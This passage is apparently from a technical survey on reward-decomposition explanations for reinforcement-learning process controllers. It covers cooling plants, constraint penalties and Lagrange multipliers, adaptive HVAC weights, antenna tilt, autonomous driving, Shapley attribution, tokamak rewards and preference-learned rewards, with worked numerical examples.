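Another chart ranked the controller's observations by their effect on each pump. The error in tank 2 had the largest effect on pump 1, and the error in tank 1 had the largest effect on pump 2. This pairing fits the inverse responses in the simulation, and Johansson and colleagues recommend it when most of the water flows through the upper tanks first. Here the ranking almost reveals the objectives, because the errors are both observations and parts of the reward. On a distillation column, the controller might respond to a temperature for the sake of either energy or quality, and only the split reward could show which.

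### From water levels to energy and quality

The quadruple tank is closer to a plant than a grid world or a lunar lander is, because it has continuous moves, delays and two conflicting aims. But its reward contains only two level errors and a penalty for pump changes, which resembles the valve penalty on the invented column. The level errors have the same form and weight, so nobody had to make a trade-off like deciding how much extra steam to use for a purer product.

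The timing is also easier in the tanks than in a real plant, where energy costs money as soon as the steam flows but a laboratory may take an hour to report on quality. With the tanks' discount factor and step length, a controller would give almost no weight to a result that late. A longer horizon would require longer rollouts, over which simulator errors can build up further.

The process Kim and colleagues studied was itself a simulation, so their simulator matched it exactly. They judged the explanations themselves, without operators or other participants, so their description of them as accurate and intuitive is an opinion.

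## Cooling systems: constraint penalties and changing weights

The owner of a large building mostly wants its cooling plant to use less electricity, as long as the rooms stay comfortable and the equipment runs within its limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that ran two such plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google built the controller with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems.

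The plants chill water, which cools the air in the buildings. Every five minutes the controller recommended 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with no penalty for breaking a limit.

### Limits kept outside the reward

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the limits on settings by never proposing a forbidden one, but respecting the sensor limits required a forecast, so Luo and colleagues trained a neural network with 25 outputs. One predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Each of the others predicts the highest or lowest value that one sensor will reach in that time.

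Ten copies of the network, trained from different starting points, make every prediction. Their average is the forecast μ, and their standard deviation σ measures how much they disagree. The controller generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discards any that fail the test for a sensor's upper limit *u*:

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\le u$$

From the rest, it picks the combination with the lowest $\mu_E+\sigma_E$, the predicted power plus its uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it experiments instead by choosing at random, with a preference for combinations that might use little energy. If no combination passes, the plant's usual rule-based controller takes over.

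The limit predictions share some network layers with the energy forecast, but the controller never adds the two together, so nobody had to decide how many kilowatts a degree is worth. Luo and colleagues say they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who run the buildings.

To measure the savings, they alternated daily between their controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after every switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the sensor limits about as often as the old one.

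This is good evidence that the whole system worked, but not that separate limit predictions caused the savings, because the team had no time to test the parts individually. The trials also took place between the hot and cold seasons, and savings were smaller at high temperatures and loads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there.

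### What the operators could have seen

An RDX for this controller would have only one bar, for energy, and could make a sound choice look like a mistake. Here are three invented settings for chilled water, with an upper limit of 45 °F on the supply temperature:

| Setting | Predicted power | Highest supply temperature | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 44 °F | 500 ± 5 kW | 44.3 ± 0.2 °F | Chosen |
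| 45 °F | 498 ± 12 kW | 44.6 ± 0.2 °F | Allowed, but power less certain |
| 46 °F | 480 ± 5 kW | 44.9 ± 0.3 °F | Discarded |

The chosen setting, 44 °F, has the highest predicted power of the three. The controller rejects 46 °F because the temperature forecast plus its uncertainty is 45.2 °F. It ranks 44 °F above 45 °F because predicted power plus uncertainty is 505 kW at 44 °F and 510 kW at 45 °F. An operator could follow these choices from a display of the forecasts, their uncertainty and the limits. The display should also mark the experiments, which would number about 14 a day at 5% of decisions.

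Such a display would have helped in a real case. The 45 °F limit applied to the main supply pipe, but a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on that pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main supply to 45 °F. An operator who saw only the 47 °F setting might have switched the controller off.

Luo and colleagues themselves looked for conflicts between limits. Sometimes the limits left no settings to choose from. At other times they kept the new controller from making moves it would otherwise have made, and that the rule-based controller did make. The team then worked with Trane to relax the limits. A log of which limit removed which move would make these conflicts easier to find. It would not explain how many chillers were running, which separate hand-written rules decided.

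### Safety margins in chemical processes

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, use a similar design for simulated chemical processes. One network predicts the reward, and another for each limit predicts the worst violation from now until the end of the batch:

$$\hat g_{j,t}=\max_{t'\ge t}\,g_{j,t'}$$

Here $g_{j,t}$ is how far the process is above limit *j* at time *t*, and is negative when the process is below the limit. The maximum over time isn't a sum over steps like a reward, but it doesn't need to be, because the controller only checks whether it is above zero. Unlike a total, the maximum also distinguishes ten steps at 0.1 degrees over a limit from one step at 1 degree over, which may be far more dangerous.

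Pan and colleagues also tighten each limit by a safety margin, which they adjust in simulation until violations are rare enough. For a process in which microorganisms produce a pigment, the margins reduced the probability of a violation from 82% to 1% and lowered the final product concentration by only about 2%. For a chemical reactor, the margins reduced the probability from 44% to 9% but also reduced the amount of product by 22%. An explanation should show the margin next to the limit. With a 10-degree margin on the reactor's 420 K limit, for example, the controller would reject a move predicted to reach 415 K, and an operator who saw only the limit might not understand why.

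Data-centre cooling provides some evidence for enforcing limits outside the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that corrected moves after the controller had chosen them. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on reward shaping. But it also learned by imitation before reinforcement learning, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

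### What a penalty bar leaves out

The more common approach is to put a price on the limit. *PC-Gym*, for example, demonstrates its limits by subtracting a penalty coefficient times the total violation from the reward. The resulting penalty bar combines two things that an operator would want to know separately:

$$Q_{\text{penalty}}(s,a)=-P(\text{breach})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid\text{breach}]$$

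The first factor is the probability that the plant breaks the limit after this move. The second is the average discounted penalty if it does.

Suppose the engineers of the invented distillation column charge 1,000 if the liquid at the base floods the column and 10 if it briefly goes over a lower warning level:

| What the controller expects | Probability | Cost if it happens | Penalty value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
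| A possible flood | 1% | 1,000 | −10 |
| A certain brief excess | 100% | 10 | −10 |

If raising the steam prevents either a brief excess or a possible flood, and lowers the energy reward by 3, the RDX is +10 for the penalty and −3 for energy in both cases. The penalty outweighs energy, so the MSX is also the same. But an operator might accept the brief excess to save steam, and would want to know about a possible flood.

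Large penalties also magnify errors. After a bad disturbance, the chance of a flood might be about 50% whichever move the controller makes, so both penalty values would be near −500. A 2% error in one of them would be 10, more than twice the margin of 4 that decided the original comparison. The difference bar could then come entirely from estimation error.

A display should show the probability and severity of a breach separately, with severity in the plant's own units, such as centimetres above the limit and minutes spent there. Engineers can train an extra output to predict the probability and leave that output out of the composite value. Ruggeri and colleagues' event-forecasting method could also predict when a breach would occur.

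Rollouts can supply both figures too, but rare events need many of them. If the true probability of a breach is 1%, 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 rollouts, and only about 25 of those would contain a breach from which to estimate the severity.

### Raising the penalty during training

A large penalty makes the value drop sharply at the limit, and neural networks fit sharp drops poorly. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the resulting errors can spread to states well within the limits. To address this, they start with a small penalty factor and double it each time the critic's error falls below 30% of its maximum. In their main test, the factor rose from 0.05 to 20.

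The test was a simulated vehicle with limits on its position and speed. They trained 100 controllers with each form of penalty:

| Penalty | Stayed within limits | Also achieved a low cost | Average violation by the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed amount for any violation | 82 | 42 | 0.948 |
| Proportional, factor fixed at 20 | 62 | 48 | 2.051 |
| Proportional, factor raised to 20 | 93 | 83 | 0.137 |

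Raising the factor clearly helped in this small problem. A journal version, *A dynamic penalty approach to state constraint handling in deep reinforcement learning* (Yoo, Zavala and Lee, 2022), adds a battery management problem, where the results were also good.

Because the factor changes during training, explanation bars from different stages are not comparable. The same predicted violation would have a bar 400 times as tall at the end of the vehicle test as at the start. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the factor out of the penalty head and multiplying by it afterwards, as with any other component weight. After training, the factor stays at 20, so the bars can be compared.

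Yoo and colleagues also combine the vehicle's four limits into one penalty, a smooth approximation of the largest violation. A single bar for this penalty would not show which limit was the problem, so a display would need a separate forecast for each limit.

### Multipliers that learn the price

Engineers can also let the training process find the weight. They set a budget *d* for the total violation, and a *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as the price of using it. The controller maximizes $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$, where $Q_R$ is the value of the ordinary reward and $Q_C$ is the expected total violation. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured violation *C* with the budget and updates the price:

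$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\bigr)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the controller exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine how this multiplier governs the trade-off between performance and safety.

Suppose warmer chilled water saves 4 in energy but adds 2 units of expected violation. At λ = 1 the penalty bar is −2, and the controller chooses the warmer water by a margin of 2. At λ = 3 the bar is −6, and the controller rejects the warmer water by the same margin. The energy and violation forecasts are the same in both cases, so a display should show the second bar as 2 units of violation multiplied by a weight of 3.

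The multiplier λ can also reflect past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update works like integral control in an ordinary process control loop. It adds up past errors, so it tends to overshoot and oscillate. After a series of violations, λ can stay high for some time even though the controller is back within its budget. Stooke and colleagues reduce the problem by also responding to the present error and its rate of change. Calculating the best multiplier exactly would not remove the jumps in λ, because for a fixed policy it switches from zero to its maximum as soon as the violation crosses the budget (*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

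The final policy can depend on the starting value of the multiplier λ. In the experiments of *CSPO* (2026), a standard method often produced overly cautious policies when λ started high, and could lead to long periods of violations when it started low. If the engineers freeze λ after training, they can print its fixed value next to the bar. If λ keeps changing, as in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where it rises in early episodes and then slowly declines, the display has to record its value for every move.

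At its best value, a multiplier is the extra reward that the plant could earn if the budget were one unit larger, which economists call a shadow price. A fixed penalty often has no such meaning, because it only has to be large enough. In the method described in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), a fixed penalty gives the same solution as the original limit if its factor exceeds the largest multiplier. If that threshold is 15, factors of 20 and 200 lead to the same best policy, but the penalty bar for a rejected move is ten times as tall with a factor of 200. An operator could easily mistake the taller bar for a greater danger.

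### Weights that follow the weather

In theory the multiplier should depend on the state and the move, according to *EigenSafe* (2025), although its own implementation uses a single number. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, deliberately vary the weights in a heating and cooling controller. The reward at time *t* is

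$$R_t=\alpha_t\,R_{\text{comfort},t}+(1-\alpha_t)\,R_{\text{energy},t}$$

and in winter the comfort weight is

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(|T_{\text{out}}-T_{\text{ref}}|-17.5)}}$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the outdoor temperature and $T_{\text{ref}}$ a reference for indoors, both in °C. During occupied hours the reference is 22.5 °C, the middle of the comfort range. The comfort weight is then 0.12 at 7 °C outside, 0.50 at 5 °C and 0.88 at 3 °C.

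Four degrees are therefore enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that more heating improves the unweighted comfort value by 0.30 and worsens the energy value by 0.20, and that the outdoor temperature stays constant:

| Weighted difference for more heating | 3 °C outside | 7 °C outside |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comfort | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| Energy | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| **Margin** | **+0.24** | **−0.14** |

The bars add up to the margin in both columns. The forecasts for the building are the same, so the bars differ between columns only because the controller's weights have changed. An operator who saw the comfort bar shrink from 0.26 to 0.04 might conclude that heating had become less effective. Showing the unweighted difference next to the current weight would prevent this mistake.

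The sum stays exact when the outdoor temperature varies, but the weight has to remain inside the forecast:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha_tR_{\text{comfort},t}\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t(1-\alpha_t)R_{\text{energy},t}\Bigr]$$

If a component's weight is constant, an engineer can multiply its unweighted value by the weight at any time. This is wrong when the weight changes, because comfort this afternoon may count for less than comfort now. The critic therefore needs to learn weighted values for the decision and separate unweighted values for the display.

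The weight can also change when the weather doesn't. At 8 pm in winter, the reference drops to 15 °C because the building is no longer occupied. If it is 3 °C outside, the comfort weight immediately falls from 0.88 to 0.004. The controller observes the current comfort limits but not the time of day, so its critic can't predict the change at 7:55 pm.

The energy component also needs a better label. Within the comfort range, it rewards low energy use. If a room is too cold in winter, it rewards higher use, rising from −0.5 to −0.2 when heating power goes from 2,250 to 3,600 watts. An operator would see a bar labelled "energy" count in favour of using more energy. The component measures whether energy use suits the room temperature, so it partly repeats the comfort objective.

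Wang and colleagues tested the controller in simulations of a Belgian house in January and an office near Denver in October. It outperformed a rule-based controller and two other learned controllers in the house, and roughly matched model predictive control. In their summer formula, the daytime comfort weight falls from almost 1 at 30 °C to 0.5 at 40 °C and less than 0.01 at 45 °C, although they write that it rises with the outdoor temperature. The Denver test probably never got hot enough to reveal this, but a display of the weight would show it on the first extremely hot day.

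A component can also depend on whether the plant has broken other limits. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, ranks its hard limits and penalizes only the highest-ranked one that the controller breaks. Suppose the plant is outside both a flow limit and a lower-ranked temperature limit. A move that corrects the flow would make the temperature penalty appear for the first time, so the RDX would show the move as bad for temperature even if the temperature stayed the same. The display should therefore list every broken limit, including those that the reward currently ignores. (Some cooling rewards are not even sums: *DCoPilot* (2026) adds a temperature term and a power term, then clips the total to between −1 and 1.)

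### When the plant makes a different move

All these explanations are for the move the controller chose, which may not be the move the plant makes. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a recommendation before passing it to the equipment. An operator might then read the reasons for a setting that the plant never used.

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on data from a campus building with solar panels and a battery. If a controller tries to charge a full battery or drain an empty one, the simulator leaves the battery idle and applies a penalty. According to the paper's formula, this penalty replaces the usual reward based on electricity costs in that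 step.

Suppose the battery is full, the electricity part of the reward is −2 while the battery idles, and the penalty is −5. The component values for this step, ignoring later steps, would be:

| Reward component | Idle | Charge, replaced by idling | Difference for idle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Penalty | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **−5** | **+3** |

The battery idles in both cases and the building buys the same electricity, but the RDX makes it look as if charging would have saved 2 on electricity. If the penalty were added to the electricity reward instead of replacing it, the electricity difference would be zero and only the penalty bar would remain. Butt and colleagues describe an "additional penalty", so their program may already work this way.

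A display should show both the requested and the applied move, for example "requested: charge; applied: idle, because the battery is full". It also has to attach the component values to the right move. If the critic learns from requested moves, its value for charging a full battery predicts the result of idling with a penalty. If it learns from applied moves, it may have no reliable estimate for the requested move.

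Butt and colleagues explain their controllers without splitting the reward. They retrain them without certain inputs and fit decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no rules, to their moves. When the best controller was retrained without the electricity price, its profit over the existing system fell from about €568 to €31, so the price clearly mattered. The first rule in the best controller's tree, to discharge if the battery is more than 90% full, is easy to check. But when the tree controlled the battery, it earned only about €29. The tree leaves out most of what made the controller profitable, and an operator who relied on it would often misjudge the controller's moves.

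## Rewards that are not sums: antenna tilt, driving and a tokamak

Penalties and changing weights make a cooling controller's bars harder to read, but as long as the reward is a sum, the bars still add up to the total. Engineers also write rewards as logarithms, products, or an approximation of the worst of several scores. A score in such a reward has no fixed contribution, so anyone who wants separate bars has to choose a rule for dividing the reward, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite explanations of the same move.

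### Two rewards for tilting an antenna

Mobile operators can tilt the antennas of their base stations remotely. Tilting an antenna further down shrinks the area it covers but raises its capacity, the number of users it can serve at once. It also changes the interference between neighbouring cells. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a simulated city network with seven base stations and 2,000 users. For each cell it tilts the antenna up, tilts it down or leaves it alone, and it receives the reward

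$$r=\log\bigl(1+\text{coverage}^2+\text{capacity}^2+\text{quality}^2\bigr)$$

where quality measures how little the cells interfere.

Suppose coverage rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If capacity and quality are both zero, the reward rises by ln 1.64 − ln 1.25, or 0.27. If the squares of capacity and quality sum to one, the same improvement adds ln 2.64 − ln 2.25, or 0.16. An engineer therefore can't say how much the improvement in coverage added to the reward without also stating the other two scores.

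Dropping the logarithm would simplify the reward to a plain sum of squares, but a controller trained on that sum could behave differently, and its bars would explain that controller instead of the original. Within a single step, the two formulas rank all outcomes the same way, because a logarithm always rises with its input. Over several steps, they can disagree. Suppose the squares sum to 0 in one step and 2 in the next, or to 0.9 in both. The plain totals are 2 and 1.8, so the uneven pair ranks higher. With the logarithm, the totals are 1.10 and 1.28, so the steady pair ranks higher.

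Vannella and colleagues trained their controller on records of an existing tilt policy, and their method keeps to that policy for moves that the records rarely contain. The controller may therefore leave an antenna alone because it has little data on the alternatives, and no reward bar would show that reason.

Another group at Ericsson used a sum for the same task. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, simulated seven base stations and 10,000 users with the reward

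$$R=0.6\times[\text{signal strength}>-110\text{ dBm}]+0.4\times[\text{signal quality}>13\text{ dB}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Signal strength stands for coverage, and signal quality is the ratio of the signal to interference and noise. They trained the controller with the decomposed values of Juozapaitis and colleagues, so the two component values do add up to the composite value.

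The bars are exact but leave out something a network engineer would want to know. Here is what three invented changes in signal strength would do to the coverage reward in one step:

| Signal before | Signal after | Change in coverage reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −111 dBm | −109 dBm | +0.6 |
| −125 dBm | −111 dBm | 0 |
| −109 dBm | −95 dBm | 0 |

The smallest improvement earns all the reward, and the two large ones earn none. A coverage bar of zero could mean both moves keep the signal far above the threshold, or that both barely reach it. When the forecast is uncertain, the component value reflects the chance of passing, but a lower value might just as well come from a failure that is certain to happen a few steps later.

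Terra and colleagues used the two components to compare whole policies, rather than using these bars to explain single moves. They summarized the controller's behaviour as written rules, such as when it tilts an antenna up. When their simplest rules replaced the neural network, the average reward per step fell from 0.554 to 0.544. The coverage part rose, so the signal-quality part must have fallen by more. This is a sound use of the split, since a planner deciding whether to adopt the rules can see which service would get worse.

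### How DriveZero divides a product

*DriveZero*, an automated driving system that a team at Xiaomi described in September 2026, learns from a controller the team trained in simulated traffic. The controller receives a penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching its goal, and a reward for driving well. This last reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1, for crossing lanes, keeping to the centre line, staying clear of the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The team multiplied the scores so that a high score on one cannot make up for a serious failure on another.

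Six of the critic's eight outputs correspond to these scores. To train them, the program divides the product at every step. Score *k* receives

$$r_k=\frac{1-q_k}{\sum_j(1-q_j)}\times\frac{1}{110}\prod_j q_j$$

where $q_k$ is the score and 110 is the number of steps in a training run. The fraction on the left is the score's share of all the deficits, a deficit being the distance from a perfect 1. If all six scores are perfect, each receives a sixth. If a collision or similar event ends the run, all six receive nothing. The shares always add up to the driving reward, so the split leaves the controller's overall goal unchanged.

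The team says the rule exists "solely to provide structured critic targets", but also says that the split structures diagnostics. The rule divides the reward that the car earned and gives the largest share to the worst score, so an output named "comfort" is not the value of comfort, although an engineer who sees it will probably read it that way. If two scores are 0.1 and 0.2 and the rest are perfect, the product is 0.02, of which the score of 0.1 receives 0.0106 and the score of 0.2 receives 0.0094 (leaving out the factor of 1/110, here and below).

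Suppose the car can either keep its distance from the vehicle ahead or close in on it. Comfort scores 0.5 either way. Time to collision scores 0.9 if the car keeps its distance and 0.5 if it closes in, and the other four scores are perfect. Keeping the distance earns 0.45, of which a sixth (0.075) goes to time to collision and the rest (0.375) to comfort. Closing in earns 0.25, split equally at 0.125 each. Counting only this step, the RDX for keeping the distance is therefore −0.05 for time to collision and +0.25 for comfort. This makes the safer move look as if it gives up safety for comfort, although comfort scores the same in both cases.

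The rule can still work for training. The team's controller averaged 93.01 in six driving tests, and it can drive without readable outputs. It also has nearly what an RDX requires. Before each move, it can simulate several alternatives for a few steps and score each one by the rewards along the way plus the critic's estimate at the end. It replaces its usual move only if an alternative scores better by a set margin. An engineer could record those scores by component with little extra work, but would first need a better rule for dividing the product.

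Even good bars would explain only this controller, not the planner that drives from camera images. That planner imitates the controller's trajectories and uses a separate scoring network to pick among its own proposals.

### Charging the shortfall, and the Shapley value

An engineer could instead start from a perfect reward of 1 and measure how much each score reduces it. With scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.02, a shortfall of 0.98. Lowering the first score from 1 to 0.1 reduces the product by 0.90, and then lowering the second from 1 to 0.2 reduces it by only another 0.08. In the reverse order, the second score accounts for 0.80 of the shortfall and the first for 0.18.

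| Order of charging | Score of 0.1 | Score of 0.2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of 0.1 first | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Score of 0.2 first | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average of both orders | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

Whichever score comes first looks like the main culprit, because the loss it causes leaves less for the other to destroy. The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. With *m* scores, the share of score *i* is

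$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* is a set of scores already changed from perfect to their actual values, and *v*(*S*) is the total loss when the rest stay perfect. The bracket is the extra loss from adding score *i*, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the scores in *S* come before score *i*. Six scores have 720 orders but only 64 sets, so a program can calculate the exact shares at every step.

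Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole. Members who always contribute equally receive equal shares, and a member who never changes the result receives nothing. If a group plays two games, each member's share of the combined result is the sum of the shares from the two. Because of this last condition, a program can divide a controller's reward at each step separately and add up the discounted shares over time. Each share then acts as an ordinary reward component, and a critic can learn a value for it.

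These conditions say nothing about the starting point. Perfect scores are one possibility, but an operator who asks why the car kept its distance wants a comparison with closing in. For the two driving moves above, three rules give these differences in favour of keeping the distance:

| Rule | Time to collision | Comfort | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The rule in *DriveZero* | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
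| Shapley value, starting from perfect scores | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Shapley value, starting from the other move | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

All three add up correctly. When the baseline is perfect scores, even the Shapley value gives comfort a nonzero bar, because the same lack of comfort lowers the reward more when the rest of the drive is good. Only a direct comparison of the two moves gives comfort a bar of zero.

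The direct comparison is the best of the three for an operator, but a critic can't learn it one move at a time because the shares depend on both moves. A program would have to simulate the two moves side by side and divide the difference among the objectives at every step.

### Rewards that follow the worst score in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller, trained at DeepMind, that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second on a tokamak in Lausanne. In its first demonstration, the controller took the plasma through several shapes, with a typical error of 0.75 cm in the position of the plasma's edge.

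The reward turns each objective, such as the plasma's current, position or shape, into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores with a geometric mean or a "smooth max". A geometric mean of *m* equally weighted scores is the *m*-th root of their product. Both methods mainly reward improving the worst score, but still reward improving the others. If a simulated run breaks an operating limit, the controller receives a large negative reward.

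At Google DeepMind, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula of the smooth max:

$$\text{SmoothMax}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

This is an average of the scores $x_i$ in which each weight depends on the score itself. At α = 0, it is an ordinary weighted average. When α is well below zero, low scores count for much more, and Tracey and colleagues write that below about −5 the reward nearly equals the worst score. With two equally weighted scores and α = −5, the formula gives:

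| Score A | Score B | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.548 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.538 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.655 |

Raising A from 0.5 to 0.9 adds less than half of what B adds by going from 0.5 to 0.6. Raising A from 0.9 to 1 lowers the reward, because A's weight in the average shrinks as A improves, which moves the average back towards B. At α = −5, raising any score that is more than 0.2 above the combined reward has this effect. A correct bar would then count against the move that controls A better, and an engineer would probably mistake the bar for a bug.

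Fusion researchers still use such rewards. For the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) combines three shape scores with a smooth maximum at α = −5. For EAST, a tokamak in China, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) combines about a dozen named components with a smooth minimum. Some of these components apply only while the plasma touches the wall and others only after it has moved away, so a bar can appear or vanish because the experiment has entered a new phase.

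The Shapley value fits this kind of reward poorly. If the reward is the strict minimum of two scores, 0.1 and 0.2, it falls 0.9 short of a perfect 1. The Shapley value attributes 0.5 of that shortfall to the lower score and 0.4 to the higher one, yet raising the higher score to 1 would gain nothing while the lower stayed at 0.1. An engineer looking for something to fix would do better with a display that shows which score is lowest and how far it could rise before another became the lowest.

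The experiment lasts only a second or two, so an operator could not use an explanation while it runs. The tokamak also lacks the data for one. Degrave and colleagues' critic has a single output, and they put only the network that chooses the voltages on the machine, where the controller doesn't compute the reward. Explanations would have to come afterwards from the simulator, which is slow. Tracey and colleagues report about 2 seconds of computing for each typical step in training. With Degrave and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, rewards fade to less than 1% of their value after 500 steps, so a rollout of that length would take roughly 17 minutes for each move. That is acceptable when a physicist wants to review one puzzling moment.

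### What clipping hides

Tokamak scores also stop rising once an error is small enough. Tracey and colleagues give an error a score of 1 if it is at or below a "good" value, and 0.1 if it is at a "bad" value. In the original settings these values were 0.005 and 0.05, apparently in metres. Shape errors of 1 mm and 4 mm would then both score 1, so a bar for shape would show no difference between them.

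That difference doesn't affect the controller's reward either, so the bar represents the reward accurately. In a task that only required holding one shape, the controller's typical shape error was 0.57 cm, just above the point where the score reaches 1. When the team set the good error to zero and the bad error to 2.5 cm, the typical error fell to 0.20 cm. A designer can thus use a flat bar to see that the controller has stopped optimizing that objective, which may or may not be what the designer wants.

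Clipping is more dangerous near a limit. In the EAST reward, the score for coil currents stays at 1 until a coil reaches 95% of its maximum current, then falls linearly to 0.05 at 100%. A move that takes a coil from 60% to 94% has no effect on this score at that step, but a further rise to 97.5% cuts the score roughly in half. The component value may already reflect the coming drop, but a physicist would get a much clearer warning from the current itself.

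A reward's terms still add up if one of them is clipped internally, but not if their total is clipped. Suppose the temperature and power terms in the cooling reward of *DCoPilot* are −0.8 and −0.6. Their sum is −1.4, but the controller receives −1, the lower limit. Improving the temperature term to −0.5 wouldn't change the reward, because the sum would be −1.1, still below the limit. An engineer who logs the terms before clipping can see how often the total is clipped. If this is rare, bars for the unclipped terms will usually be close to right.

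### Rewards learned from an expert's preferences

Sometimes nobody writes a formula for the reward at all. At the Technical University of Dortmund, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, learned one from an expert's judgments about a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The expert saw two ten-minute stretches of operation and chose the better one. A neural network then learned to predict a reward for every minute, so that the predicted totals $R_A$ and $R_B$ of two stretches matched the choices:

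$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If one stretch's total is 1 higher than the other's, there is a 73% chance that the expert prefers it. The team collected 2,133 comparisons and averaged three such networks.

The learned reward adds up over time, but at each step it is a single number with no named parts, calculated from the reactor's four states and the present and previous feed rates. The team noticed that their expert rejected stretches with too much biomass, disliked high levels of substrate (the sugar-like feed) and preferred more penicillin. They programmed these objectives as automatic labelling rules, but the learned reward doesn't separate them. Applying the Shapley value to the network's inputs would show how much biomass or substrate affected the reward, but not whether biomass mattered because it makes penicillin later or because too much of it breaks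 the limit.

Gerold and colleagues inspected the learned reward with heatmaps, which show it for every combination of two inputs with the other four fixed. The maps showed that the reward did not mark the biomass limit clearly. Shortening the stretches to five minutes made the limit sharper. With 20-minute stretches, the network mainly rewarded biomass instead of penicillin, and two of the three best controllers broke the limit 171 and 283 times in the tests. The length of the stretches the expert watches therefore affects what the reward measures. Heatmaps are a good check on a process with six inputs, as the team points out, but would be hard to use on a plant with fifty.

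The team also tried a hybrid reward, which adds a learned correction to an ordinary formula with terms for penicillin, changes in the feed and violations of the limit. All the controllers started from a network that imitated model predictive control imperfectly:

| Controller | Average return | Violations in the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.4 | 3 |
| Preference reward | 106.8 | 0 |
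| Written formula | 108.9 | 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.1 | 0 |
| Preferences without a reward model | 112.2 | 1,857 |
| Model predictive control | 116.2 | 0 |

The four middle rows show the best controller for each method. The hybrid's lead over the written formula is too small to rely on, because its third-best controller did worse than the third-best of either the formula or the preference reward. The hybrid does have a clear advantage for explanations, because an RDX would have three named bars and one for the expert's judgment. The names should be read with some caution, since the labels also favoured penicillin and the learned correction may include some of penicillin's value. If the expert's bar is decisive for most moves, the engineers should look for an objective they forgot to write down.

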